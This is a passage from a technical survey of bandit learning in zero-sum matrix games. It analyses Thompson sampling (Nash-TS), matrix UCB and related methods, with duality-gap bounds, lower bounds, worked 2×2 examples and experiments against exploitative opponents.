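| Bai and Jin | $H^4S^2mn/\varepsilon^2$ | $mn/\varepsilon^2$ | No, as far as anyone knows |
| Xie and colleagues | $H^4S^3m^3n^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $m^3n^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | $H^3Smn/\varepsilon^2$ | $mn/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |

The middle row looks poor because Xie and colleagues designed their method for games with many states and a linear structure, which gives no advantage on a plain table. Liu and colleagues' method needs fewer rounds than Bai and Jin's entirely because of how the bounds depend on the number of steps and states. For a single matrix, the two methods need the same number of rounds up to logarithmic factors, and Liu and colleagues' method improves only the running time.

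All of these methods rely on bonuses. *Incentivize without bonus*, a 2025 paper on Markov games by Yang and colleagues, does without them. As Abe and colleagues describe the version for matrix games, each iteration computes equilibrium strategies for the current payoff estimate, then collects two observations using strategy pairs that differ from the equilibrium strategies. The cumulative duality gap is again of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, but it is measured on the computed strategies, which the players do not use to gather data. The bound therefore does not cover the payoff the players lose while exploring. This is acceptable if the aim is to find an equilibrium and use it afterwards, but if the payoffs of every round matter, it is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the strategies played.

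## Thompson sampling when both players share one posterior

Bai and Jin's method controls the duality gap, but it requires computing a general-sum equilibrium in every round. Thompson sampling can avoid this if both players use the same randomly drawn table. Each round then requires only the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and one linear program gives both strategies.

This is Nash-TS. Abe and colleagues analyse it in its plainest form, with no bonuses and no forced exploration after the opening rounds.

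### One round of Nash-TS

The learner first plays every cell once, which takes $mn$ rounds. Its prior is flat, meaning that every real number is an equally plausible payoff before any data, so a cell has a proper posterior only after it has been played once. Each later round has four steps.

1. For every cell, draw $\tilde A_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(\hat A_{ij},\,\sigma^2/N_{ij})$, independently of the other cells.
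2. Compute a Nash equilibrium $(x_t,y_t)$ of the drawn table. If there are several, a fixed rule picks one.
3. Draw the row from $x_t$ and the column from $y_t$, independently.
4. Observe the noisy payoff and update the average and the count of that one cell.

The learner must know the noise level $\sigma$, but it does not need to know $T$, which appears in the bonuses of matrix UCB.

Take the matching game from the previous section, in which the row player earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, with $\sigma=1/5$. Suppose that each cell has had 25 visits and that all four averages happen to be correct. Each draw then has a standard deviation of 0.04 around the true payoff, and a typical drawn table is

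$$\tilde A=\begin{pmatrix}1.05&-0.03\\0.02&0.96\end{pmatrix}.$$

In its equilibrium, the row player chooses top with probability 0.465 and the column player chooses left with probability 0.490. In the true game, this pair of strategies has a duality gap of 0.045.

### Errors inside and outside the supports

Abe and colleagues prove that if $A$ has a unique Nash equilibrium, the expected cumulative duality gap of Nash-TS satisfies

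$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\operatorname{Gap}(x_t,y_t)\Big]\le C_{\text{mix}}\sqrt T+C_{\text{out}}\ln(eT)+C_0 .$$

The three constants depend on the payoff matrix, its size and the noise, but not on $T$. If the equilibrium is pure, $C_{\text{mix}}=0$ and the total grows only logarithmically. If it is fully mixed, $C_{\text{out}}=0$. This bound is for a fixed game, whereas the $\sqrt T$ bound for Bai and Jin's method holds for all matrices, with no constants that depend on the matrix.

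The square-root term comes from errors in the cells where both actions belong to the equilibrium supports. Uniqueness implies that the two supports have the same size $d$. Let $C$ be the drawn table restricted to these $d\times d$ cells and $F=C-A$ its error there. If $F$ is small, the equilibrium of $C$ is still fully mixed, so in the drawn table every row in the support earns the same amount $v$ against $y$, and every column in the support yields $v$ against $x$. In the true game, therefore,

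$$(Ay)_i=v-(Fy)_i,\qquad (x^\top A)_j=v-(x^\top F)_j ,$$

and $v$ cancels when the two are subtracted:

$$\operatorname{Gap}(x,y)=\max_j\,(x^\top F)_j-\min_i\,(Fy)_i .$$

In the matching example, the two terms are 0.034 and −0.011, and their difference is the 0.045 above. The gap is at most twice the largest error in $F$. Errors shrink like $1/\sqrt t$ as visits accumulate, so their sum over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T$.

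When the equilibrium is pure, $F$ is a single number and the two terms cancel. A player with one action in the support plays it with probability 1, however wrong the estimate of the equilibrium cell is. The sampled table only has to rank certain payoffs correctly.

The logarithmic term comes from actions outside the equilibrium supports. Such an action does worse than the supported actions against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, but it may look better in a payoff table drawn from the posterior. As in an ordinary bandit, a multiple of $\ln T$ observations is enough to rule it out, provided they come from the cells that pair it with actions in the opponent's support. If the equilibrium is fully mixed, there are no such actions and the logarithmic term disappears.

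For pure equilibria, Ito and colleagues had already proved logarithmic external regret for a method in which each player sees only its own payoffs. The cumulative duality gap is at least as large as the sum of the two external regrets, so a logarithmic bound on the gap is a stronger guarantee than one on the regrets. But Nash-TS needs more information, including both players' actions and a common draw.

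### A wrong draw need not expose the wrong cell

Nothing in the algorithm forces the players to revisit a cell, so the proof must show that they do so anyway.

Abe and colleagues show that the chance of an accurate draw for a cell inside the supports stays above a positive constant, whatever the visit counts are. With few visits the posterior is wide, so a draw can land near the truth even if the average is poor, and with many visits the average is itself near the truth. When the draws for all the relevant cells are accurate together, the players mix over the correct supports and play each action in them with at least some probability $p>0$, so they observe any given support cell with probability at least $p^2$. Support cells therefore cannot stay at low counts for long, and the expected number of rounds with a badly wrong draw inside the supports is bounded by a constant that does not depend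 on $T$.

Outside the supports there is a difficulty that ordinary bandits do not have. A bandit learner that overrates an arm plays it and sees its payoff. In a game, an overrated cell can change the equilibrium in such a way that the players go somewhere else. Consider

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.6\\0.4&0.7\end{pmatrix},$$

whose unique equilibrium is the top-left cell. Suppose that the players know three cells exactly and have seen the bottom-left one once, with a payoff of 0.4. With $\sigma=1/5$, its drawn value is normal with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. If the draw is 0.8, the row player finds the bottom row attractive. The column player, facing the bottom row, prefers to give up 0.7 on the right rather than 0.8 on the left. The equilibrium of the drawn table is therefore the bottom-right cell. The players go there, observe about 0.7, exactly as expected, and learn nothing about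 the cell that misled them. The duality gap in that round is 0.3.

The method recovers because smaller errors are more likely, and they lead the players to try bottom-left. If the draw falls between 0.5 and 0.7, the bottom row still looks better than the top row against left, but left is now also the column player's best reply to the bottom row. The players choose bottom-left and see its payoff. A draw above 0.7 has probability 0.067, and a draw between 0.5 and 0.7 has probability 0.242, so on average the players waste about 0.28 rounds at bottom-right for each visit to bottom-left.

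In the general proof, Abe and colleagues likewise compare the probability of a bad round with that of a milder event, in which exactly one outside action looks slightly profitable and the others look unprofitable. The equilibrium conditions then force the players to use that action, together with every action in the opponent's support, with probabilities bounded away from zero, so they have a real chance of observing the cell that lacks data. Each cell can be observed only order $\ln T$ times before it no longer lacks data, so the expected number of bad rounds is also of order $\ln T$.

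The average itself can also be misleading. If the single observation of bottom-left had been 0.9 instead of 0.4, a draw would still fall between 0.5 and 0.7 with probability 0.136, so the players would return to the cell after about seven rounds on average. The proof bounds the expected number of rounds with such misleading averages by a constant.

### The exact growth rate

For mixed equilibria, Abe and colleagues also find the constant in front of $\sqrt T$. In the long run the players visit cell $(i,j)$ of the supports in a fraction $x^\star_i y^\star_j$ of the rounds. After $t$ rounds its average has a variance of about $\sigma^2/(t\,x^\star_iy^\star_j)$, and the draw adds the same amount again. Multiplied by $\sqrt t$, the errors of the drawn table therefore behave like a matrix $W$ of independent normal variables with mean zero and variance $2\sigma^2/(x^\star_iy^\star_j)$. Putting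 $W$ in place of $F$ in the formula for the gap gives

$$\Lambda=\mathbb E\Big[\max_j\,(x^{\star\top}W)_j-\min_i\,(Wy^\star)_i\Big],$$

where $i$ and $j$ range over the supports. The expected gap in round $t$ is about $\Lambda/\sqrt t$, and since $\sum_{t\le T}1/\sqrt t\approx2\sqrt T$,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t\le T}\operatorname{Gap}(x_t,y_t)\big]}{\sqrt T}=2\Lambda .$$

If both players mix uniformly over $d$ actions, the formula becomes

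$$\Lambda=2\sigma\sqrt{2d}\;\mathbb E\big[\max(G_1,\dots,G_d)\big],$$

with $G_1,\dots,G_d$ independent standard normal variables. For $d=2$ the expected maximum is $1/\sqrt\pi\approx0.564$. With $\sigma=1/5$ this gives $\Lambda\approx0.451$, so the cumulative gap is about $0.90\sqrt T$, or 285 after 100,000 rounds. That is an average of 0.003 per round, and by the end the gap in a single round is half that.

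The formula does not contain the payoffs, so doubling all of them in the matching game while keeping the noise the same does not change the coefficient. The players' probabilities are then half as far from equilibrium, but a deviation of a given size loses twice as much.

The equilibrium probabilities do matter. For supports of two actions, the expectation works out to

$$\Lambda=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\left(\frac1{\sqrt{x^\star_1x^\star_2}}+\frac1{\sqrt{y^\star_1y^\star_2}}\right).$$

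If both players use one of their actions only a tenth of the time, the total after 100,000 rounds rises from 285 to about 476, because they get few observations of the rarely played cells. Actions outside the supports do not affect the coefficient, so for uniform equilibria it grows with the size of the support, like $\sqrt{d\ln d}$, not with the size of the table.

### How much better another method could be

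Abe and colleagues complement these results with two lower bounds. For square games with $m\ge4$ actions per player, payoffs between $-R$ and $R$, and any learning rule whatever, there is for every $T$ a matrix with a unique fully mixed equilibrium on which the expected cumulative gap is at least

$$\frac1{8192}\min\Big\{\frac{RT}{m},\;\sigma\sqrt{mT\ln m}\Big\}.$$

The proof uses a payoff matrix with $R/2$ on the diagonal and a small unknown amount added to each row. The players divide $T$ rounds among $m$ rows, so they observe at least half of the rows no more than $2T/m$ times each. They therefore cannot know all the added amounts well enough for the column player to make every row equally unattractive, so some row remains profitable for the row player.

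The constant in the lower bound is tiny, so the bound is informative only about the growth rate. For $m=4$, $R=1$, $\sigma=1/5$ and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.02, while the asymptotic formula for Nash-TS gives about 740 for a uniform equilibrium over four actions. The difficult matrix can also change with $T$, so the bound does not by itself rule out a method with slower growth on every fixed mixed game.

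For pure equilibria the lower bound does concern a fixed matrix, but one of a special form, $A_{ij}=u_i+v_j$. Row 1 has the largest $u_i$ and column 1 the smallest $v_j$, so the best action never depends on what the opponent does. Take any rule whose cumulative gap grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$ on this matrix and on the nearby ones in which another action becomes best. In the limit its expected gap, divided by $\ln T$, is at least

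$$2\sigma^2\left(\sum_{i\ge2}\frac1{u_1-u_i}+\sum_{j\ge2}\frac1{v_j-v_1}\right).$$

This is the Lai and Robbins lower bound for an ordinary bandit, applied once to each player, and the proof follows the outline of theirs. A rule that plays a bad row too rarely cannot distinguish the true game from one in which that row is best. With two actions each, differences of 0.1 and $\sigma=1/5$, the expression is $1.6\ln T$, about 18 after 100,000 rounds. So the logarithm in the upper bound is necessary for these games, though the constants in the two bounds differ.

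### Six games, 100,000 rounds

Abe and colleagues tested Nash-TS on four small games and two large ones. Three of the small games are 3×3 and have unique equilibria. One equilibrium is pure. In another, both players use probabilities (1/5, 3/5, 1/5). In the last, both play their first two actions with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and never play the third action. The fourth small game has three rows, two columns and several equilibria. One large game has 25 actions per player and the other has 50, and both have payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds with $\sigma=1/5$, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

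The two competitors were matrix UCB, used by both players, and PMO-LB, a method from *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) designed to keep the current strategies close to equilibrium. PMO-LB works in epochs that double in length. At the end of each epoch, it solves a game estimated from that epoch's data alone, with a penalty that keeps every action's probability above zero.

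Nash-TS had the smallest final mean gap in all six games. Its advantage over PMO-LB was large in the game with a pure equilibrium and in the one where both players leave an action unused. In the fully mixed game, the two performed about equally. This fits the theory, since a penalty that keeps every action in play hurts performance most when the equilibrium leaves some actions unused.

The comparison is fairer to PMO-LB, which Abe and colleagues tuned, than to matrix UCB, which they did not. For every game, they tried 41 strengths of PMO-LB's penalty in separate validation runs and kept the best. Matrix UCB's bonus in a 3×3 game was about $1.44/\sqrt{N_{ij}}$, or 7.2 times the standard deviation of a Nash-TS draw for the same cell. The bonus is that wide because the proof behind it must cover the worst case, and a narrower one might do better in practice. The experiment shows that Nash-TS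 beats matrix UCB as published, with bonuses scaled to the noise, but it does not separate the effect of sampling from the effect of bonus width.

A comparison with a greedy learner isolates the effect of sampling. The greedy learner also plays each cell once, but then always plays the equilibrium of the table of averages. Its results varied far more from run to run than those of Nash-TS. The 2×2 example above shows how this can happen. If the first observation of bottom-left is 0.9, the greedy learner goes to bottom-right, never sees bottom-left again, and has a gap of 0.3 in every later round. Abe and colleagues also ran the bonus-free method of Yang and colleagues. Nash-TS again had the smaller final gap in all six games, even though the count for the other method left out the strategies it uses to gather data and included its computed strategies only once per two observations.

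The runs also support the exact coefficient. For the two 3×3 games with mixed equilibria, the formula gives a gap of about $1.88\sqrt T$ in the fully mixed game and $0.96\sqrt T$ in the other, or 594 and 303 after 100,000 rounds. In both games, the measured gap divided by $\sqrt t$ approached the predicted coefficient within the run.

### Games with several equilibria

The theorem requires a unique equilibrium. A payoff table whose entries come from a continuous distribution has a unique equilibrium with probability 1, so the random games in the experiments qualify. Games with exact ties may have more than one, and real games often have ties, for instance when two actions lead to the same outcome.

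The example from the previous section in which two matrix UCB players could overlook a cell is such a game:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&0\\1/2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column player must play left, but the row player can play top with any probability up to 1/2. A rough calculation suggests that Nash-TS does worse than $\sqrt T$ here. The two left cells are equal, so noise determines which is larger in a drawn table. If bottom-left is larger, the players choose it, which is an equilibrium. If top-left is larger by some small $\delta$, the column player plays right with probability about $\delta$, and the row player plays top with a probability near 1/2 whose exact value depends on the right-hand cells. Since $\delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt t$, the players visit the right column only on the order of $\sqrt T$ times in $T$ rounds, so their estimates of its two cells are off by order $T^{-1/4}$. When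 these errors make top look safer than it is, the row player chooses it too often by a similar amount, which the column player could exploit by moving right. Over $T$ rounds the gaps add up to order $T^{3/4}$.

This argument is heuristic, but it suggests that the result itself, and not just the proof, depends on the equilibrium being unique. The good result of Nash-TS on the experimental game with several equilibria is weak evidence to the contrary, because the column player's only equilibrium strategy in that game plays each column half the time, so neither column becomes rare.

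Near-ties cause a milder problem. If the bottom-left payoff in the example is 0.501 instead of 0.5, the equilibrium is unique and pure, and the cumulative gap eventually grows only logarithmically. But $C_{\text{out}}$ contains the factor $\sigma^2/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the accuracy needed to order the payoffs reliably. Here $\rho$ is at most 0.0005, so with $\sigma=1/5$ the factor is at least 160,000, and the bound is vacuous for any run of ordinary length.

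*Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (Xiang, Wang and Cai, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds even when the game has several equilibria. Its algorithm, OnGameLearn, can explore by Thompson sampling, confidence bounds or occasional uniform play. It estimates every cell, adds a small entropy term to the game so that the estimated equilibrium is unique, and keeps each action's probability above a floor that falls slowly with time. Each pair of actions therefore has a probability of at least $\epsilon_t^2/(mn)$ in round $t$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the exploration level, so the players never stop observing any cell.

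The floor determines the rate. Up to logarithmic factors, the cumulative duality gap is at most of order

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon_t}\sqrt{\frac{mn}{t}}+\epsilon_t+\eta_t\right),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the weight of the entropy term. The first term in the bracket is the cost of inaccurate estimates and the second the cost of exploring. A high floor makes the first small and the second large. They balance at $\epsilon_t$ of order $t^{-1/4}$, which gives $\sqrt{mn}\,T^{3/4}$, while an $\eta_t$ of order $t^{-1/2}$ adds only $\sqrt T$. This bound holds with high probability and not in expectation.

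For 100,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is about 5,600 and $\sqrt T$ is about 316, so Nash-TS has a much better guarantee where the equilibrium is unique. Xiang and colleagues accept the weaker guarantee partly because they also want confidence intervals for every payoff, including those of actions that good players avoid. They also let the payoffs depend on observed circumstances, as when two hotels set prices and demand varies with the season. Their simulations on a fixed matrix used the versions with confidence bounds and with occasional uniform play, so the theorem is the only evidence for the Thompson sampling version.

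### When each player draws its own table

Nash-TS requires both players to use the same posterior draw, which is natural if a single program trains both sides. Two separate players could share a random seed, but rivals have little reason to agree on one. If each player draws its own table from the same posterior, $x_t$ and $y_t$ come from equilibria of different games, and the theorem of Abe and colleagues no longer applies.

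Separate draws are not obviously worse than a common draw. In the 2×2 example with a doubtful bottom-left cell, the row player chooses bottom whenever its own draw exceeds 0.5, and the column player chooses left unless its draw exceeds 0.7. The players reach the doubtful cell with probability 0.288, compared with 0.242 under a common draw. But the general proof requires both strategies to solve the same table, so it does not cover separate draws, and this example does not establish a general result for them.

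Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, study separate draws in Markov games. Both players see all states, actions and payoffs, so they hold the same posterior. Before each episode, each draws its own model of the game and computes equilibrium strategies for it. With a single state and a single step per episode, the setting reduces to a matrix game, and for payoffs between −1 and 1 their bound becomes

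$$\left|\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\big(V-x_t^\top Ay_t\big)\Big]\right|\le37\sqrt{mnT\ln(mnT)} ,$$

where the expectation also averages over the prior from which the true game comes.

Given the history, the true table and the row player's draw have the same distribution, so the drawn game and the true game have the same expected value. In the drawn game, $x_t$ guarantees at least the drawn game's value against any strategy, including the one the column player actually uses. The expected regret is therefore at most the expected difference between the drawn and true payoffs of the cells the players visit, which shrinks with each visit. Applying the same argument to the column player gives the bound in the other direction. Matrix UCB reaches an analogous inequality by using an optimistic estimate for every cell, whereas Thompson sampling only requires the draw to be right on average.

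But the bound is on signed Nash regret, so gains and losses cancel across possible games as well as across rounds. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, two identical learners have zero expected Nash regret however badly they play. The result is therefore much weaker than a bound on the cumulative duality gap, and it does not show that separate draws lead to equilibrium.

The experiment by Yueh and colleagues has the same limitation. It placed two players on a 3×3 grid that wraps around at the edges, with one trying to keep its distance and the other trying to get closer. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.75, and each episode lasted ten steps. When both players used posterior sampling, the average regret over 50 runs stayed close to zero. This is consistent with equilibrium play, but also with two evenly matched players who are both far from equilibrium.

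When only the evading player used posterior sampling, its regret was lowest against an opponent that used an estimated model to best-respond to the evader's past action frequencies, and highest against one that knew the true game and played its equilibrium strategy. Yueh and colleagues prove that their upper bound on expected regret holds for a single posterior sampler against any opponent that learns only from the shared history. The bound does not cover an opponent that knows the payoff matrix, and O'Donoghue and colleagues show that such an opponent can make a Thompson sampler's regret grow in proportion to $T$.

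## How the choice of opponent changes the outcome

Thompson sampling can fail completely in a game with two actions per player and a single unknown payoff. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove this with the table

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}r&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $r$ is 1 or −1 with equal prior probability and the learner, who is the row player, knows the other three payoffs. In each round the learner draws a value of $r$ from its posterior and plays the maximin strategy of the resulting table.

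If $r=1$, the top row and the right column are each the better choice whatever the opponent plays, so the equilibrium is the top-right cell and the value is 0. If $r=-1$, both players play each action with probability 1/2 at equilibrium, and the value is −1/2.

### An opponent who withholds information

Suppose that $r$ is 1, and that the opponent knows this and always plays right. In half of the rounds the learner draws $r=1$ and plays top, which earns the value of the game. In the other half it draws $r=-1$ and mixes evenly. It therefore plays bottom in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time. Because the opponent never plays left, the learner never observes $r$ and its posterior never changes. Its Nash regret therefore keeps growing by 1/4 per round, reaching 250 after 1,000 rounds.

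The opponent gives up nothing to achieve this, since right is its equilibrium strategy. It doesn't need to know what the learner is doing, because right is its best reply to every action the learner can take.

The two-point prior simplifies the arithmetic but is not needed for the failure. With a standard normal prior for $r$, a negative draw of $-s$ makes the learner play bottom with probability $s/(1+s)$. Averaged over all draws, including positive ones, this comes to about 0.19 per round, so the loss still grows linearly. The failure does require an opponent who never plays left. If the opponent plays left by mistake once in 100 rounds and payoffs carry no noise, a learner with the two-point prior sees $r$ after 133 rounds on average. It loses about 32 before then and nothing afterward.

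### The same game in self-play

If the column player also uses Thompson sampling, with the same prior and noiseless payoffs, it no longer knows $r$. When it draws $r=1$, it plays right, and when it draws $r=-1$, it plays left half the time.

If each player makes its own draw, the row player chooses top with probability 3/4 and the column player chooses left with probability 1/4. They reach the informative cell with probability

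$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac3{16}$$

per round, so they discover $r$ after 5.3 rounds on average. With one shared draw, as in Nash-TS, they either both go to the top-right cell or both mix evenly. The probability is then $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac18$, and discovery takes 8 rounds on average. Once they have seen $r$, both play the equilibrium.

Until then the expected duality gap is 1/2 per round in both versions, so the cumulative gap is about 2.7 with separate draws and 4 with a shared one. Separate draws are faster here because the row player can draw 1 and play top for certain while the column player draws −1 and tries left. That combination is impossible with a shared draw.

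The learner's rule is the same in both settings, so the difference must come from what the opponent knows. An opponent who plays right in every round without knowing $r$ causes no regret on average over the prior. If $r=1$, the learner loses 1/4 per round, as before. If $r=-1$, the learner earns −1/4 per round, which is 1/4 more than the value, so the loss and the gain cancel. This cancellation is how the bound of Yueh and colleagues, which averages over the prior, can hold against every opponent that learns only from the shared history. An informed opponent plays right when $r=1$ and mixes evenly when $r=-1$, so the learner never gets the gain that would offset its loss. Its regret averaged over the prior is then 1/8 per round. The theorem of Abe and colleagues for Nash-TS also excludes such an opponent, since it requires both players to solve the same drawn table.

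### Why an optimistic learner escapes

Let $C$ be the table that a matrix learner solves in some round, $V_C$ its value and $x$ the learner's maximin strategy in it. In $C$, the strategy $x$ earns at least $V_C$ against every column. If the opponent plays column $j$, the learner's loss in the true game therefore satisfies

$$V-(x^\top A)_j\;\le\;(V-V_C)+\big(x^\top(C-A)\big)_j .$$

The last term is the error in the column that the opponent plays, and visits to that column reduce it. The difference $V-V_C$ is positive when $C$ makes the game look worse for the learner than it is, possibly because of a column that the opponent never plays. In the example, a draw of $r=-1$ gives $V_C=-1/2$, while the true value is 0 and the learner knows the right column exactly. The whole loss of 1/2 comes from this pessimism, which no observation corrects.

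For matrix UCB, $V-V_C$ is never positive as long as the confidence bounds hold. In the example, the bonus on the unseen cell makes top look better in both columns, so the learner plays top in every round. It loses nothing, although it never observes $r$. If $r$ were −1, the opponent could exploit this optimism only by playing left, which would reveal the overestimated payoff to the learner.

O'Donoghue and colleagues describe the distinction as deterministic versus stochastic optimism. A Thompson sampler is optimistic in some rounds and pessimistic in others, and an informed opponent can exploit the pessimistic rounds. In an ordinary bandit this does no lasting damage, because bad choices are self-correcting. K-learning, a Bayesian rule that is optimistic in every round, always plays top in the example and has zero regret.

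### An opponent that exploits slow corrections

Matrix UCB has a Nash regret of order $\sqrt T$ against every opponent, up to logarithmic factors. Maiti and colleagues show that an opponent can force losses of that order in a single, apparently easy game:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&0\\0&1/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

At equilibrium the row player chooses top with probability 1/3 and the column player chooses left with probability 1/3. The value is 2/9.

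In its simplest form, the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy for the first half of the rounds and best-responds for the second half. The first half costs neither player anything, because both rows earn exactly 2/9 against the equilibrium strategy. But it leaves the learner with uneven data. The left column receives a third of the visits and the right column two thirds, so the bonuses in the left column are larger. The learner chooses its mixture so that both columns look equally good under the inflated payoffs. As the left column looks better than it should, the learner plays top, the row that pays there, too rarely. From the visit counts, its probability of top after $t$ rounds works out to about

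$$\frac13-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8T^2)}{t}} .$$

The opponent now switches to left, where the learner earns 2/3 times its probability of playing top. With $T$ equal to a million, the learner plays top with probability 0.326 instead of 0.333 at the halfway point and so earns about 0.005 less per round.

Each play of left adds data about left and moves the learner back towards 1/3, but very slowly. The bonus is $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$, with $n$ already proportional to $T$, so one more visit changes it by only about $T^{-3/2}$, ignoring logarithms. The error is about $T^{-1/2}$, so correcting it takes a number of rounds proportional to $T$. A loss of $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ per round over that many rounds adds up to order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$.

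In a rough calculation that ignores noise, the learner returns to the right mixture once both columns have been visited equally often, which takes another $T/6$ rounds. Over a million rounds, its total loss is about 350, while the published upper bound for matrix UCB allows about 21,800. This opponent confirms the bound's growth rate, but the loss it causes is far smaller than the bound permits. In the formal proof, Maiti and colleagues modify the first phase so that the opponent immediately punishes the learner whenever the learner's probability of playing top leaves the range from 0.33 to 0.34. The learner then either loses enough during this phase or ends it with the visit counts the argument requires.

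Exp3 and its relatives have the same limit, since they use only the payoffs of their own actions. Maiti and colleagues test such methods on the game with rows $(0.75,0.25)$ and $(0,1)$, in which the learner should play top with probability 2/3. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, both rows earn 1/2, so a learner of this type has no reason to prefer the 2/3 mixture, and in the case they analyse it plays both rows equally often. The opponent then shifts its mixture towards left by $1/(100\sqrt T)$. This shift is too small for the learner to detect in $T$ rounds, but it lowers the learner's total payoff by about $\sqrt T/400$.

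Knowing the payoffs better does not remove the problem either. Even if the learner sees a noisy copy of the entire table after each round, playing the equilibrium of the averaged table still leads to regret of order $\sqrt T$ against a best-response opponent. After $t$ rounds the estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt t$, and the opponent always plays the column where the resulting error hurts the learner. Maiti and colleagues prove that every learner that ignores the opponent's past actions has regret of this order.

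### Following the opponent's moves

One algorithm uses the opponent's actions directly. It first estimates the payoff table well enough to confine the equilibrium strategy to a narrow interval. After each round, it moves its strategy slightly within that interval, towards the row that would have done better against the column the opponent just played.

For two rows, a short calculation shows why this works. Let $p_t$ be the probability of top in round $t$, $p^\star$ its equilibrium value, and $a_j=A_{1j}-A_{2j}$ the advantage of top in column $j$. In a fully mixed game the equilibrium strategy earns $V$ in both columns, so the learner's loss when the opponent plays column $j$ is $(p^\star-p_t)\,a_j$. If the learner updates by $p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta a_j$, expanding the square gives

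$$(p^\star-p_t)\,a_j=\frac{(p_t-p^\star)^2-(p_{t+1}-p^\star)^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta a_j^2}{2}.$$

When the opponent gains a lot, the learner moves closer to equilibrium. Over $n$ rounds the squared distances cancel except at the two ends, and the total loss is at most

$$\frac{(p_1-p^\star)^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta n}{2}$$

if the differences $a_j$ are at most 1 in size. Keeping $p_t$ inside an interval that contains $p^\star$ can only help, since moving a point back into the interval brings it closer to $p^\star$.

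A learner with no information about $p^\star$ must allow for a starting distance of up to 1. Its best step size is $1/\sqrt n$, which gives a bound of $\sqrt n$. If the learner has already located $p^\star$ to within $1/\sqrt n$, it can use steps of $1/n$, and the bound is 1 however long the phase lasts. These smaller steps cover a distance of $1/\sqrt T$ in about $\sqrt T$ rounds, while matrix UCB's corrections need a number of rounds proportional to $T$.

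The actual algorithm must use estimated differences, which adds a logarithmic factor. It repeats the procedure in phases that grow as the data accumulate, and the number of phases is also logarithmic, so the Nash regret is of order $(\ln T)^2$ for a fixed game.

With bandit feedback the difficulty is to get the estimates at all, since the opponent can stay away from a column. Maiti and colleagues solve this for 2×2 games. In the example above, a learner who plays top with a probability somewhat above 1/3 cannot lose against left, so an opponent who wants to gain has to play right and thereby provides data on that column. With a probability below 1/3 the roles of the columns are reversed. The algorithm switches between two such strategies, and the opponent must either complete the table or give up its gains. The resulting bound is

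$$\frac{c_1\ln T}{\Delta^3}+\frac{c_2(\ln T)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

with $c_1$ and $c_2$ absolute constants and $\Delta$ the smallest difference between two payoffs in the same row or column.

Maiti and colleagues simulated the game with 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal, comparing this algorithm with matrix UCB and Exp3 over horizons from ten rounds to 100 million. They used three opponents: the one that switches halfway, one that best-responds throughout, and one that chooses between the two behaviours during the first half according to the learner's strategy. The growth of matrix UCB's and Exp3's losses approached $\sqrt T$ in all three cases. The new algorithm's losses grew more slowly and were the smallest at long horizons.

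*Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) extends the result from 2×2 games to all finite matrix games, again for a learner that sees the opponent's actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues had conjectured that no logarithmic bound for a fixed game could hold against every opponent. Together, the two results nearly refute this conjecture, leaving only the gap between a logarithm and a power of a logarithm.

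### Games in which the learner need not mix

The opponents in the last two sections exploit small errors in a mixture. A learner that always plays a single row avoids such errors, at the price of a lower benchmark. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, study a version of matrix UCB called Maximin-UCB. It inflates every cell and then plays the one row whose worst inflated entry is highest. They compare its earnings with the pure maximin value

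$$v=\max_i\min_j A_{ij},$$

the most that a player can guarantee without randomising.

As long as the confidence bounds hold, every inflated entry in the chosen row is at least $v$. If the players land on a cell that pays $v-\Delta$, its inflated entry must be too high by at least $\Delta$. This can happen only while the cell has had fewer than about $\ln T/\Delta^2$ visits. Each visit falls short of $v$ by $\Delta$, so the cell's total shortfall is at most of order $\ln T/\Delta$, no matter how the opponent behaves.

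If the game has a pure equilibrium, $v$ equals the value of the game, so this is a logarithmic bound on Nash regret. In rock-paper-scissors $v$ is −1, the lowest possible payoff, so the bound holds however the learner plays.

The same work shows that arbitrary opponents can be harder than self-play, even when the equilibrium is pure, if the learner sees only its own payoffs. Let $\Delta_r$ be the learner's loss from playing the wrong row against the equilibrium column, and $\Delta_c$ the opponent's loss from playing the wrong column against the equilibrium row. In self-play, the known bound on external regret scales as $1/\Delta_r+1/\Delta_c$. Ito and colleagues prove that, when $T$ is large enough, every such learner must sometimes lose order $1/(\Delta_r\Delta_c)$ against the worst opponent. With both gaps at 0.1, the two expressions are 20 and 100.

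The opponent plays the wrong column with probability about $\Delta_r$, in a game where the wrong row gives the learner a very high reward against that column. The two rows then have almost the same average reward, so the learner cannot identify the better one. The opponent loses some reward by playing the wrong column, but gains more from the learner's mistakes.

### Rock-paper-scissors against different opponents

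O'Donoghue and colleagues ran the matrix learners and Exp3 on rock-paper-scissors for 1,000 rounds and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The noise was normal with variance 1, as large as the payoff for a win, and the Bayesian learners started from a standard normal prior for every cell. They measured absolute Nash regret and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each learner's current strategy and the uniform equilibrium, which is zero only when the two are identical.

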